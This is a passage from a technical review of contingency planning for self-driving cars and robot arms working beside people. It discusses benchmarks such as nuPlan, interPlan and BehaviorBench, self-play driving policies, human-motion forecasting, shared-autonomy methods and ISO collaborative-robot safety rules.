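A safety guarantee covers only the futures and error limits that its designers assumed. Suppose a planner comes with a proof that each branch is safe if people stay within a certain distance of their predicted paths. If 10 per cent of encounters match none of its branches, and people stay within that distance in 95 per cent of the rest, the proof covers 0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5 per cent of encounters. In the other encounters, the robot may still avoid a collision, because many forecasting errors are harmless and it keeps replanning.

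Ma and colleagues point out that better calibration cannot recover a hazard that the model does not represent. At the left turn, a model could estimate the probabilities of "yields" and "does not yield" perfectly and still have no branch for the driver who slows down and then speeds up.

The guarantee also depends on the definition of safety. Many proofs define it only as keeping a minimum distance between the robot and other road users. Ma and colleagues give the example of an assertive merge that causes no collision itself but makes a line of drivers behind brake one after another. The robot could satisfy a distance rule throughout, even if two of those drivers collided with each other.

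Ma and colleagues propose that robots check their assumptions while operating. If the evidence is too weak, the robot should gather more information, wait or abandon the manoeuvre. These checks are most useful before the robot commits to the manoeuvre, when abandoning it would only cause a delay.

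## Do planners without explicit contingencies drive as well?

On nuPlan, the most widely used benchmark for driving planners, a planner that assumes every other car will keep its current speed beats many planners that forecast how drivers will react. Neural networks that choose each action without an explicit forecast or plan get some of the highest scores. If these simpler methods drive as well as a contingency planner, there is little reason to build scenario trees or estimate branching times.

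### How nuPlan tests a planner

*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) describes the benchmark, which draws on about 1,300 hours of recorded driving. Each test lasts 15 seconds. The planner receives a detailed map and the positions and speeds of everyone nearby, so it does not have to interpret camera images or laser scans.

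The score for a scene is a weighted average of progress, comfort, time to collision and speed-limit compliance, multiplied by penalties. These penalties usually reduce the score to zero if the robot causes a collision, leaves the road, drives the wrong way or barely moves.

In one version of the test, the other cars replay their recorded movements. In the reactive version, they stay in the centre of their lane and follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a rule for keeping a safe distance from the vehicle ahead:

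acceleration = a [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s*/s)²]

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ its target speed, s the gap to the vehicle ahead, s* the safety margin and a the maximum acceleration. The exponent δ sets how sharply the acceleration falls as the car nears its target speed. With δ = 4, a car travelling at 10 m/s with a target of 15 m/s and a gap of twice the safety margin accelerates at about 0.55a. If the gap shrinks to the safety margin, the car brakes at about 0.2a. Pedestrians follow their recorded movements in both versions.

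### PDM-Closed

Dauner and colleagues' own planner, PDM-Closed, uses the same rule to drive the robot. It generates 15 candidate trajectories by combining five target speeds (from 20 to 100 per cent of the speed limit) with three lane positions (the centre and one metre to either side). The planner simulates each one for four seconds, assuming that everyone else keeps their current speed and direction, and picks the one with the highest score. If that trajectory would cause a collision within two seconds, the robot brakes hard instead.

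On Val14, the standard set of 1,118 scenes, PDM-Closed scored 92 with reactive traffic and 93 with replayed traffic. The car-following rule alone scored 77 and 76, and the best learned planner in the comparison scored 72 and 73. A version of PDM with an added network that forecasts the robot's own long-term path won the 2023 nuPlan challenge against 24 other teams. PDM-Closed benefited partly from ranking its candidates by a formula very similar to the benchmark's own score.

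PDM-Closed would wait at the left turn, like the fixed planner in the opening example, and would never edge in to test whether the driver will yield. Its high score suggests that edging in rarely matters on Val14.

### Better forecasts in the same planner

If contingency planning matters because the future is uncertain, removing the uncertainty should help a lot. Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?* by giving several planners perfect forecasts. For replayed traffic, they supplied everyone's recorded movements, and for reactive traffic, they ran the car-following rule to compute how other cars would respond to the robot's plan.

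With replayed traffic, perfect forecasts raised PDM-Closed's score on Val14 only from 92.8 to 93.8. That gain is roughly the most that contingency branches could add to the same planner in this test, because a planner that prepares for several futures cannot on average do better than one that knows which future will happen. The limit excludes any benefit from influencing other drivers, since replayed cars do not respond.

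The researchers could not run this test on PDM-Closed in reactive traffic, because PDM-Closed makes its forecast before choosing a plan. They tested four planners that combine learned forecasting and planning more closely. Of these, GameFormer predicts everyone's movements together and refines the predictions over several rounds, and DIPP adjusts an initial plan by numerical optimisation. The table shows scores in reactive traffic, including on interPlan, a harder set of scenes.

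| Planner | Val14, own forecasts | Val14, perfect forecasts | interPlan, own forecasts | interPlan, perfect forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DTPP | 68.2 | 64.0 | 37.3 | 25.1 |
| GameFormer | 35.0 | 34.8 | 4.1 | 3.3 |
| GameFormer with DIPP | 81.0 | 81.2 | 21.3 | 19.0 |
| DIPP | 77.7 | 79.0 | 21.3 | 12.9 |

Perfect forecasts made little difference on Val14 and lowered every score on interPlan. DTPP avoided collisions better on interPlan with perfect forecasts, so it must have lost points elsewhere, possibly because its cost function had learned to work with DTPP's own imperfect forecasts. The results therefore show only that these planners make poor use of good forecasts.

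Planners still do much better with some forecast than with none. Without forecasts, PDM-Closed's reactive score fell from 92 to 86 in a test by Dauner and colleagues and to 40 in one by Distelzweig and colleagues. The second group replaced every future position with zeros, so misleading input may explain part of the larger drop.

As described earlier, the type of forecast also made little difference to *INTERACT*, a stronger planner, except in lane changes.

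Better candidate trajectories made a larger difference. Distelzweig and colleagues extended PDM-Closed with trajectories that move into other lanes along the route, and called the result SPDM. With 60 candidates each, SPDM scored 63.7 on interPlan, while PDM-Closed, whose candidates all stayed in the same lane, scored 43.0. On Val14, SPDM's score fell slightly, to 91.6.

*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026), a study of the internals of learned driving models, is more favourable to forecasting. It located the models' internal predictions of other vehicles, and replacing incorrect predictions with correct ones often led to safer plans. In near-collisions, the models had paid attention to the critical vehicle too late. The improvement was in the plans represented inside the models, so it does not contradict the closed-loop scores.

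### Learning to react through self-play

In *self-play*, copies of a driving policy share a simulated road and learn by trial and error. The policy chooses each action from what it observes at that step, so it is a contingency plan in the broad sense, but it has no branches that anyone can read. Training scores each action by everything that follows, including the policy's own later reactions, so the policy can learn to edge in and then decide.

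The largest early demonstration came from Apple, in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025). The team built a simulator called Gigaflow and used it to train a small policy network, with six million parameters, on 1.6 billion kilometres of driving, or 9,500 years' worth. Training took less than ten days on a single machine with eight graphics processors and used no recordings of human drivers.

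Up to 150 road users shared each simulated world, and the same network controlled all of them. They received rewards for reaching their goals and penalties for collisions, traffic violations and harsh movements. The weights of these rewards and penalties varied at random, so some drivers were cautious and others ran red lights. A driver could not see anyone else's goal or weights, so the network had to learn to cope with uncertainty about what others intended.

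Without further training, the policy scored 93.8 on nuPlan's reactive test, compared with 92.1 for PDM-Closed. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also tested how it responded to a scripted oncoming car. It turned left when the car yielded and gave way when the car kept going. It also overtook a vehicle that stopped unexpectedly and changed lanes to avoid one that cut in. These are contingent responses, even though the system has no separate planning or search module.

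The policy observes other vehicles' positions and speeds but not their accelerations, and its feed-forward network has no memory of earlier moments. It therefore cannot combine weak clues about a driver's intentions over several observations, which a belief update would allow.

In a long simulation, the policy drove over 3 million kilometres between incidents on average. Human drivers in the United States average about 829,000 kilometres per crash reported to the police, but the figures are not comparable because every road user in the simulation was a version of the same policy with safety-oriented settings.

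### The best policies of 2026

*TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) presents the self-play policy that outscored INTERACT on Val14 and on interPlan's usual 80 scenes, but not on the full interPlan set. The policy trained on real road maps without human demonstrations. The simulated roads contained copies of the policy, cars controlled by PDM and the IDM rule, crashed vehicles, construction zones and jaywalkers.

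This variety helps explain the high scores, but it also trained the policy on the kinds of obstacles and drivers that appear in the tests. Wu and colleagues did not retrain the policy for each benchmark, but they did adjust its driving-style settings. On the full interPlan set, it lost most of its points through slow progress.

A small amount of human driving data can help when self-play training uses few maps. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), a policy trained on 100 maps caused collisions in 28.9 per cent of tests with IDM traffic. Adding 30 minutes of human driving data reduced this to 16.8 per cent, but adding three hours reduced it only to 21.8 per cent. Training on 50,000 maps with no human data reduced it further, to 3.8 per cent.

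*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) extends the approach to policies that drive from images. These policies learn in simulation and then adapt to real-world observations. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes an attempt to reproduce Gigaflow with different software, as a step towards driving in the Estonian city of Tartu. The resulting models did not perform as well as Gigaflow.

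### Why nuPlan cannot settle the question

nuPlan hardly tests negotiation, so high scores on it are not strong evidence against contingency planning. A replayed car cannot yield, however clearly the robot signals its intentions. An IDM-controlled car reacts only to the vehicle ahead in its lane. Hallgarten and colleagues point out that it ignores a vehicle in the neighbouring lane even when the two lanes are about to merge. Dauner and colleagues themselves call the replayed cars excessively aggressive and the IDM cars unrealistically passive.

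An IDM car's response is also easy to predict, because every car follows the same formula, with no hidden choice between yielding and keeping going. A contingency planner that prepares for both may gain nothing from the second branch.

Human drivers' scores show how artificial the IDM traffic is. When Dauner and colleagues replayed recorded human driving on Val14, it scored 94 with replayed traffic but only 80 with IDM traffic. The driver's path was the same in both tests, but the IDM cars did not move as the real cars had when the driver chose it.

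Hallgarten and colleagues looked for difficult interactions in Val14 by examining the 51 scenes in which PDM-Closed scored below 60.

| Reason for the low score | Scenes |
|---|---|
| Robot started in an unsafe position, or an object suddenly appeared | 20 |
| Unsafe behaviour by IDM cars, such as running a red light | 8 |
| Basic driving failure, such as getting stuck at a stop line | 13 |
| Collision with a pedestrian who could not react | 6 |
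| Collision at a merge with a car that did not react | 4 |

None was a lane change that required the robot to interact with other drivers. A wider search of all scenes labelled as lane changes in which PDM-Closed scored below 90 also found no such case.

Gigaflow's policy had 15 collisions on Val14. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues attribute nine to faulty starting positions or sensor noise, four to pedestrians who did not react, and two to other vehicles that broke traffic-light rules. By this account, a better planner could have avoided almost none of them.

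### interPlan: harder scenes, but not always harder interactions

interPlan, a more demanding benchmark from Hallgarten and colleagues, has 80 modified nuPlan scenes, ten for each of eight types. These types include construction zones, accident sites, jaywalkers, and lane changes in light, medium and dense traffic. The robot scores zero if it gets stuck behind an obstacle, and completing the required lane changes counts towards the score.

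PDM-Closed's score fell from 92 on Val14 to 42 on interPlan, still the highest of the existing planners tested on interPlan. It scored 0 at accident sites and 9 when it had to use the oncoming lane to pass a parked vehicle.

It cannot change lanes, so it never reached the target lane in the lane-change scenes, but it still scored 62 for driving safely and comfortably in the wrong lane. DTPP reached the target lane in a third of these scenes but scored only 34 to 40. A planner that never negotiates a lane change can therefore score higher than one that tries and sometimes fails.

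The lane changes do involve the uncertainty that contingency planning addresses, because the robot does not know how soon a driver will brake for it. A good strategy is to move partly into the lane and see whether the driver behind makes room. But lane changes make up only 30 of the 80 scenes. Many of the others mainly require the robot to steer around something stationary, which helps explain why SPDM gained so much from extra candidate trajectories without better forecasts.

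### Tests with more varied traffic

Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) created a larger test, BehaviorBench, in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*. They selected 1,000 interactive scenes from Waymo's recordings, favouring those with crossing paths, near-collisions and many nearby road users. A planner scores zero for a scene if it causes a collision, leaves the road or fails to reach its goal, so it cannot earn points by waiting safely.

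The study tested planners with several kinds of simulated driver, including SMART. The self-play policy in the table is the study's own, trained with simple rewards for reaching its goal and avoiding collisions.

| Planner | IDM traffic | SMART traffic | Copies of the self-play policy | Replayed traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 24.0 | 30.4 | 29.1 | 20.6 |
| SMART | 27.7 | 36.2 | 33.3 | 37.7 |
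| Self-play policy | 46.7 | 48.5 | 59.5 | 38.8 |
| PDM-Closed with self-play policy | 48.5 | 54.1 | 59.4 | 41.7 |

PDM-Closed, which keeps to a lane and assumes other vehicles hold constant speeds, did poorly with every kind of traffic in scenes that required negotiation. On 1,000 randomly chosen scenes, however, it beat the self-play policy by 63.7 to 58.8 in IDM traffic. Its method therefore works well for routine driving but badly when the robot has to negotiate.

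The self-play policy was much better in the interactive scenes. It caused almost no collisions when driving with copies of itself, but with IDM traffic its collision rate was about ten times as high and did not fall steadily with more training. *SPACeR* (2025) similarly warns that a policy that maximises its reward in self-play may behave unpredictably and fail to coordinate safely with human drivers. This is another case of a wrong behaviour model, but here the model is implicit in the traffic the policy trained with.

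Gigaflow reduces the problem by randomising driving styles during training. Distelzweig and colleagues describe this as highly effective but resource-intensive, and they did not include Gigaflow in their comparison. They instead combined two simpler planners. PDM-Closed drives until all its candidate plans score zero, then the self-play policy takes over. Before each action, the system simulates the policy's preferred options for one second and picks the best. The combination scored highest in most of their tests, although it still assumes that other cars keep their speed.

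*nuPlan-R* (2025) keeps nuPlan's scenes but replaces the IDM cars with learned drivers that can change lanes, cut in and adjust their paths to avoid conflicts. On randomly selected scenes, replayed human driving scored 94.3 with this traffic, up from 75.9 with IDM cars, which suggests that the learned drivers behave more like the recorded ones. The IDM planner's score fell from 72.4 to 70.8, while that of Diffusion Planner, which learned from human driving, rose from 83.2 to 88.5. On harder scenes, the IDM planner lost 4.8 points and Diffusion Planner gained 6.9. The original benchmark's traffic therefore favoured the rule-based planner, at least in this comparison.

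Harder tests undermine the claim that constant-speed forecasts are enough, but they do not show that a robot needs explicit branches. The self-play policies that do well on these tests have no branches, and INTERACT returns a single trajectory. In the closest test on nuPlan, Zhong and colleagues compared scoring methods and found almost no gain from scoring plans across several futures. But Val14 is poorly suited to detecting a benefit, and a similar comparison on BehaviorBench's interactive scenes would be more informative.

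### What a company describes

PlusAI (2026), which develops self-driving software for trucks, describes a system that combines a learned policy with explicit checks. The system practises difficult negotiations with other drivers through self-play. Its planner generates several candidate trajectories, and a separate safety layer screens them for collisions and other violations before the truck commits to one.

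The company is describing its own product, not reporting a test result, and its description leaves unclear whether the truck prepares a separate response to each possible future. Crash rates could not show the benefit of contingency planning either, because they also depend on sensors, maps, routes and many other parts of the system.

The safety layer does show a practical reason to keep some explicit planning. A policy's next action may look safe, but engineers cannot tell from that action alone how the robot would stop if another driver kept going. An explicit stopping branch lets them check this before the robot moves. The check still depends on a forecast of where other people could be, so a learned policy does not remove the need to decide which futures to prepare for.

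## What changes when a robot arm shares a workspace with a person?

A robot arm at a shared workbench has to prepare for several possible human actions, as a car does at a junction. But the person and the arm work within reach of each other, so a hand can cross the gap between them in under a second. They may need the same object, and the robot's task is often to help with whatever the person is trying to do. There are also no lanes, traffic lights or rights of way to narrow down what the person will do next.

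Recordings are also scarce. Waymo's forecaster learned from 447,000 hours of driving. For *ManiCast*, Kedia, Dan and colleagues (2023) had only 61 recordings of two people cooking or setting a table, so they first trained their network on 40 hours of general human movement.

Planning is easier for a robot arm than for a car in one respect, because the arm can usually stop safely, whereas a car that stops in a junction may be hit. Holding the arm still rarely harms anyone unless it has trapped a hand or is sharing a load. Too much caution therefore mainly slows the work, and contingency planning helps here mostly by reducing that delay.

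### Two parts on a table

Suppose a person and a robot each need one of two parts, and the robot can use whichever part the person leaves. In this made-up example, the parts lie 60 centimetres apart. The robot's gripper starts 80 centimetres back from the midpoint between them and moves at 50 centimetres per second. The person begins to reach, with equal odds of going for either part, and the direction is clear after 0.8 seconds. Such early recognition is realistic. The survey *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* (2025) describes work by Pérez-D'Arpino and Shah that predicted which object people were reaching for from only part of the movement.

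| Robot's plan | Person takes left part | Person takes right part | Mean time to reach a part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait 0.8 s, then go | 2.51 s | 2.51 s | 2.51 s |
| Head for the right part, switch if necessary | 1.71 s | 2.02 s | 1.87 s |
| Move straight ahead, then turn | 1.80 s | 1.80 s | 1.80 s |
| Know the person's choice in advance | 1.71 s | 1.71 s | 1.71 s |

Moving straight ahead is the trunk of a contingency plan. After 0.8 seconds the gripper has advanced 40 centimetres and is 50 centimetres from each part. Little of the movement is wasted, because the direct route to either part also leads mostly forwards. Guessing which part will be free is nearly as fast on average, but half the time it sends the gripper towards the part the person is reaching for. The plan can include a third branch, in which the arm pauses short of both parts if the person's hand hesitates. If one part becomes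 more likely to be free, the trunk should angle towards it.

The gain depends on the layout. If the gripper started midway between the parts, any movement towards one would take it away from the other, so a trunk (the initial motion shared by the plans) would not help.

### Forecasting a hand

To use such a plan, the robot must quickly notice when the person starts to reach. Kedia, Dan and colleagues found that ordinary training is poorly suited to this. In their stirring and handover recordings, two people worked mostly on their own for 30 to 60 seconds, with a few close interactions of 4 or 5 seconds. A network that minimises its average error learns the sudden reaches badly, even though it learns the long, predictable stretches well.

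Ideally, the forecast would give each robot trajectory ξ_R the same cost as the person's true movement ξ_H. The training loss would then be

| E[C(ξ_R | ξ_H)] − E[C(ξ_R | ξ̂_H)] |,

where C is the planner's cost and ξ̂_H is the forecast movement. This is difficult to minimise directly, partly because the cost includes a collision check that gives the optimiser no gradient to follow. ManiCast approximates it by drawing half of the training examples from all moments and half from moments when the person's movement makes the robot's plan costly. One version also counts errors at the wrist five times as heavily.

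The researchers tested the forecasts on a real seven-joint arm while playing back recordings of a person. The recordings contained 10 handovers and 9 reaches into a pot the robot was stirring. The first and third columns of results show how much sooner the robot responded than one that tracked only the person's current position.

| Forecast | Stopped stirring sooner by | False alarms | Found handover place sooner by | Correct place | Time to reach it |
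|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current position | – | 0% | – | 100% | 4.59 s |
| Constant velocity | 368 ms | 67% | 246 ms | 20% | 3.77 s |
| Ordinary training | 203 ms | 0% | 189 ms | 100% | 3.87 s |
| ManiCast | 247 ms | 0% | 450 ms | 100% | 3.96 s |

ManiCast identified the handover place much sooner than the network with ordinary training, but the arm did not get there any faster. Constant-velocity prediction, which works well for PDM-Closed in routine traffic, was nearly useless for hands because they speed up and stop abruptly. A worst-case forecast treated everything within an arm's length of the person's shoulders as occupied, so the robot stayed away from the pot and could not accept any objects, which is another case of the frozen robot problem.

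The robot in these tests reacted to a single forecast, updated many times a second, and did not plan branches for different possible futures. If two reaches are equally likely, a single forecast may show the hand heading between them, where the person is not going. The person's movements were recorded, so the person could not respond to the robot, and Kedia and colleagues did not run a user study.

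The same group's *InteRACT* (2023), unrelated to the driving planner INTERACT, makes the forecast depend on where the robot plans to move its gripper. Few recordings show people working with robots, so the researchers first trained the network on pairs of people, using one person's position a second later as the plan to which the other responded. They then recorded 217 short episodes in which an operator controlled a robot arm with their own hand beside a partner. They tracked the operator too, so each arm position had a matching human position, and they trained the network to represent the two similarly.

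*InteRACT* predicted people's movements more accurately than models that ignored the partner's plan, both for pairs of people and for people with the robot. Training only on the robot recordings gave much worse results. *InteRACT* has been tested only as a forecaster, without a planner using its forecasts. These forecasts may also have the fault that Tang and colleagues found in driving. In some tasks the operator waited whenever the partner moved first, so the arm's later position partly reveals what the partner had already started to do.

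### Helping before the goal is clear

Many assistive robots first predict the person's goal and start helping only once they are confident. In *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015) proposed helping with all the likely goals at once. At each moment the robot chooses the action a that minimises

Σ_g b(g) Q_g(x, u, a),

where b(g) is its belief that the person has goal g, x is the current state and u is the person's latest action. Q_g is the cost of taking action a now and then continuing in the best way for goal g. At the table, the sideways pulls towards the two parts cancel out and the arm moves straight ahead.

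This is an approximate form of contingency planning. The robot evaluates its first action by considering a separate continuation for each goal the person might have, but it assumes that it will know the goal immediately after that action. The same assumption kept the robot waiting at the left turn. It does less harm here because the person's continued movement reveals the goal anyway.

*Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017) reports three studies of the method. One analysed data from 22 people who used a joystick to line up a fork on a robot arm with one of three bites of food. A predict-then-help system gave no assistance 69 per cent of the time. On average, it took 29.4 seconds to reach the confidence level it needed to help, whereas people using the new method finished the task in 18.5 seconds. They also succeeded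 more often.

In a simpler grasping task with 10 people, it was again faster and needed less joystick movement. But participants felt less in control and tended to prefer the predict-then-help system, although the preference was not statistically significant.

In the study closest to the table example, 28 participants each tied ribbons around four boxes while a robot stamped the boxes. The person and the robot could not work on the same box at once. The researchers analysed data from 26 of the participants.

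| Robot's method | Trials with a collision | Total time | Person's idle time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed order of boxes | 12 of 26 | 58.6 s | 1.62 s |
| Predict a box, then act | 8 of 26 | 60.6 s | – |
| Plan for all likely boxes | 0 of 26 | 65.9 s | 0.46 s |

Planning for all likely boxes avoided collisions and reduced waiting compared with the fixed order, but it made the whole task slower. Part of the delay came from its motion planner, which was less efficient than the one the other two methods used. The comparison also does not isolate the benefit of considering several goals. The predict-then-act robot stopped watching the person once it had chosen a box, which may have caused some of its collisions.

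### People adapt to the robot

Javdani and colleagues assumed that people pursue a fixed goal and act as if the robot were not helping. But some participants in the grasping study let the robot do most of the work and moved the joystick only to correct it, while others pushed against its help. When people change how they steer, the behaviour model becomes an unreliable guide to what their actions mean. The researchers avoided a related error by inferring the goal only from the joystick and not from the arm's movement. Otherwise, the robot's help towards a goal would have counted as evidence that the person wanted it.

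Pandya, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Proactive Safe Human-Robot Collaborations via Data-Efficient Conditional Behavior Prediction*, modelled adaptation directly and without a large dataset. Their method starts with an ordinary belief b(g) about the person's goal and adds a rule for how the robot's choice r might change it:

P(h | r) = Σ_g P(h | g, r) b(g),

where h is the goal the person ends up with. Suppose the robot believes with probability 0.7 that the person wants part A, and half of the people who want A would switch to B if the robot went for A. If nobody would switch the other way, the probability that the person takes A falls to 0.35 when the robot heads for it. The switching rule is written by hand. It assumes that people prefer goals that are close to them, far from the robot's goal and close to their original choice.

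In the user study, which used no physical arm, 21 people moved an on-screen character with their hand and collected diamonds alongside a simulated robot. The robot that used the rule gave way when the person seemed decided and tried to lead when they seemed unsure. It chose one goal at a time, and its plan had no branches.

| Robot | Goals the team reached | Person's hesitation | Ranked first by |
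|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the nearest goal | 18.9 | 0.95 s | 19% |
| Avoids the person's likely goal | 15.2 | 1.20 s | 33% |
| Allows for its own influence | 17.1 | 0.87 s | 47% |

The simplest robot got the most done because people could easily predict it and work around it. But in earlier simulations, where some simulated people never changed goals, the team reached only 5.4 goals with the simplest robot, compared with 7.5 with a robot that accounted for its influence on the person. Which robot looked best therefore depended largely on the assumption about how people adapt. Participants also said they often changed their choice because of the simplest robot, and few ranked it first, so the number of goals reached is an incomplete measure of how well the team works.

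When the person adapts to the robot, the trunk in the table example has a weakness. Moving straight ahead keeps the robot's options open, but it does not show the person which part the robot will take. If the person is happy with either part and waits for the robot to choose, both may hesitate. Veering early towards one part takes little extra time and makes the robot's intention clear. Javdani and colleagues cite experiments by Dragan and colleagues in which people recognised an arm's goal sooner when it exaggerated its movements.

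People also differ in how willing they are to adapt. Javdani and colleagues describe work by Nikolaidis and colleagues in which the robot learns how willing a person is during the task and steers them towards more efficient goals. The method needs too much computation for continuous movements. Steering people also raises the question of whose idea of efficiency the robot should follow.

### Shared loads and opposite responses

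When a person and a robot carry something together, the robot cannot choose a branch of its plan independently, because each feels the other's movement through the object. *Planning Human-Robot Co-manipulation with Human Motor Control Objectives and Multi-component Reaching Strategies* (2024) describes a robot that detects when the person changes the destination and adjusts its trajectory to its current estimate of the goal. In *Intent Demonstration in General-Sum Dynamic Games via Iterative Linear-Quadratic Approximations* (2024), a robot helps move a table while updating its belief about the angle the person wants. In the paper's main method, the partner who knows the goal exaggerates their movements so that the other can infer it sooner.

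Diffusion Co-Policy is a reactive policy that learned how to help carry a table from demonstrations by pairs of people. In *Learning to Assist*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) mention it as earlier work.

Sometimes the plans for different human intentions have no useful first movement in common. In the assembly task of *Hierarchical Intention Tracking with Switching Trees for Real-Time Adaptation* (2025), the arm normally keeps away from the person's wrist, but it has to move towards the wrist if the assembly fails and the person wants to guide the arm by hand. The robot reacts to one inferred intention, starting its approach as soon as one detector infers that the person wants to guide it. A second detector then verifies this, and the robot lets the person guide it once the contact force exceeds 20 newtons.

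A robot that can stop safely can also ask the person what they want. Lidard, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-Calibrated Human-Robot Interaction via Set-Valued Intent Prediction*, developed a method that prepares one action for each plausible intention. If all the actions are the same, the robot goes ahead, even if it is unsure of the person's intention. For example, it can put a carrot in a bin without knowing whether the bin is for "vegetables" or "produce". If the actions differ, the robot asks. The researchers used 400 example interactions to set how probable an intention must be to count as plausible, which gives a statistical limit on how often the robot will act wrongly.

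This is close to explicit contingency planning, except that a question takes the place of the branching time. In a sorting task with one arm and three bins, the robot completed 76 per cent of the plans correctly and asked for help in 87 per cent. KnowNo, an earlier method with similar accuracy, asked for help in 98 per cent, and a robot that never asked completed 58 per cent correctly. The person and the arm had separate work areas, so the test did not involve avoiding a moving hand. At the table, the robot would ask which part the person wanted, while Javdani and colleagues' method would already be moving the arm forwards.

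In *Knowing When to Ask* (2026), a robot infers a person's intentions from their movement and can also ask them questions. It acts on an inferred intention once its confidence passes 0.5, rather than planning a branch for each possible intention. In a simulation with 24 runs for each method, where two people controlled the simulated human, it coordinated better than a robot that always went to the nearest unfinished task.

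### Large robot policies

Vision-language-action models are large neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction directly into robot movements. Xu and colleagues trained one of them, π0.5, on 100 demonstrations of each task, in which an operator controlled an arm beside a seated partner. The resulting reactive policy completed all ten trials of a chair assembly task in which the partner could start with either the seat or the back. A smaller network without π0.5's general robot training succeeded with only one of the two orders.

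The policy had a timing fault closely related to non-anticipativity. It produced movements in blocks of 16 steps, or 1.6 seconds at the recorded speed, and the operator's later movements in a demonstration block could depend on something not yet visible when the block began. Suppose a block starts half a second before the partner holds out a hand for a screwdriver. The operator waits during the first five steps and hands over the screwdriver during the other eleven. The network learns to produce the whole block from an image in which the partner's hand is still down, so it may start the handover with no signal from the partner.

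Carrying out only the first few steps of each block before producing a new one reduces the problem but makes the arm move less smoothly. Xu and colleagues instead generated 16 candidate blocks each time and favoured those that stayed near the places where the arm had waited in the demonstrations. In their test, a partner sat still for five minutes while the arm carried out 12 steps of each block. The arm started about seven premature handovers without this method and none with it, though each figure comes from only two trials.

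Sixteen people then assembled a radio with two versions of the policy. One carried out 4 steps at a time without the correction, and the other carried out 12 with it. The 12-step version was faster and had fewer failures that required a reset, and 11 people preferred it. However, it made more small mistakes and bumped people's hands eight times, compared with once for the 4-step version. The researchers attribute the collisions to the 12-step version's slower reactions. The comparison did not include a contingency planner, so we cannot tell from it whether explicit branches would have done better.

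Other recent work adapts these policies differently. *Robotic Assistant* (2025), by An, Yang and Katzschmann, trains a policy to predict the partner's hand position alongside its own actions, but the policy still reacts without planning for separate futures. *Assistron* (2026) combines an existing policy with voice and joystick commands from a user rearranging objects into a layout the robot has not been given. The robot keeps updating its estimate of what the user wants. Users spent about half as long actively steering as with a joystick alone.

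### What the safety rules require

Industrial robots must also follow rules that do not depend on a forecast. The main standard for robots installed in a workplace is ISO 10218-2, part of ISO's *Robotics* (2025). According to IBF Solutions, it now includes the requirements for robots that work alongside people, previously published separately as ISO/TS 15066. The standard covers hand guiding, limits on contact force, and speed and separation monitoring.

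InMotion's *Cobot Safety* explains that under speed and separation monitoring, the robot adjusts its speed to its measured distance from the person and stops if that distance falls below a minimum. The robot may not come closer on the basis of a forecast that the person will move away. The summary in iTeh Standards' *Robotics* also lists protective stops and measures to prevent trapping, since stopping does not free a hand that is already caught.

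A contingency plan that ignores these rules can lose its benefit. In the table example, suppose the hand rests on the left part and the minimum distance is 50 centimetres. After the trunk, the direct path to the right part brings the gripper within 48 centimetres of the hand, so the robot has to stop until the person moves away. A planner that included the limit could avoid the stop by routing the gripper slightly wider, which would add less than a centimetre to the path. The robot might still have to move slowly, and a real system would also have to allow for the rest of the arm and the person's body.
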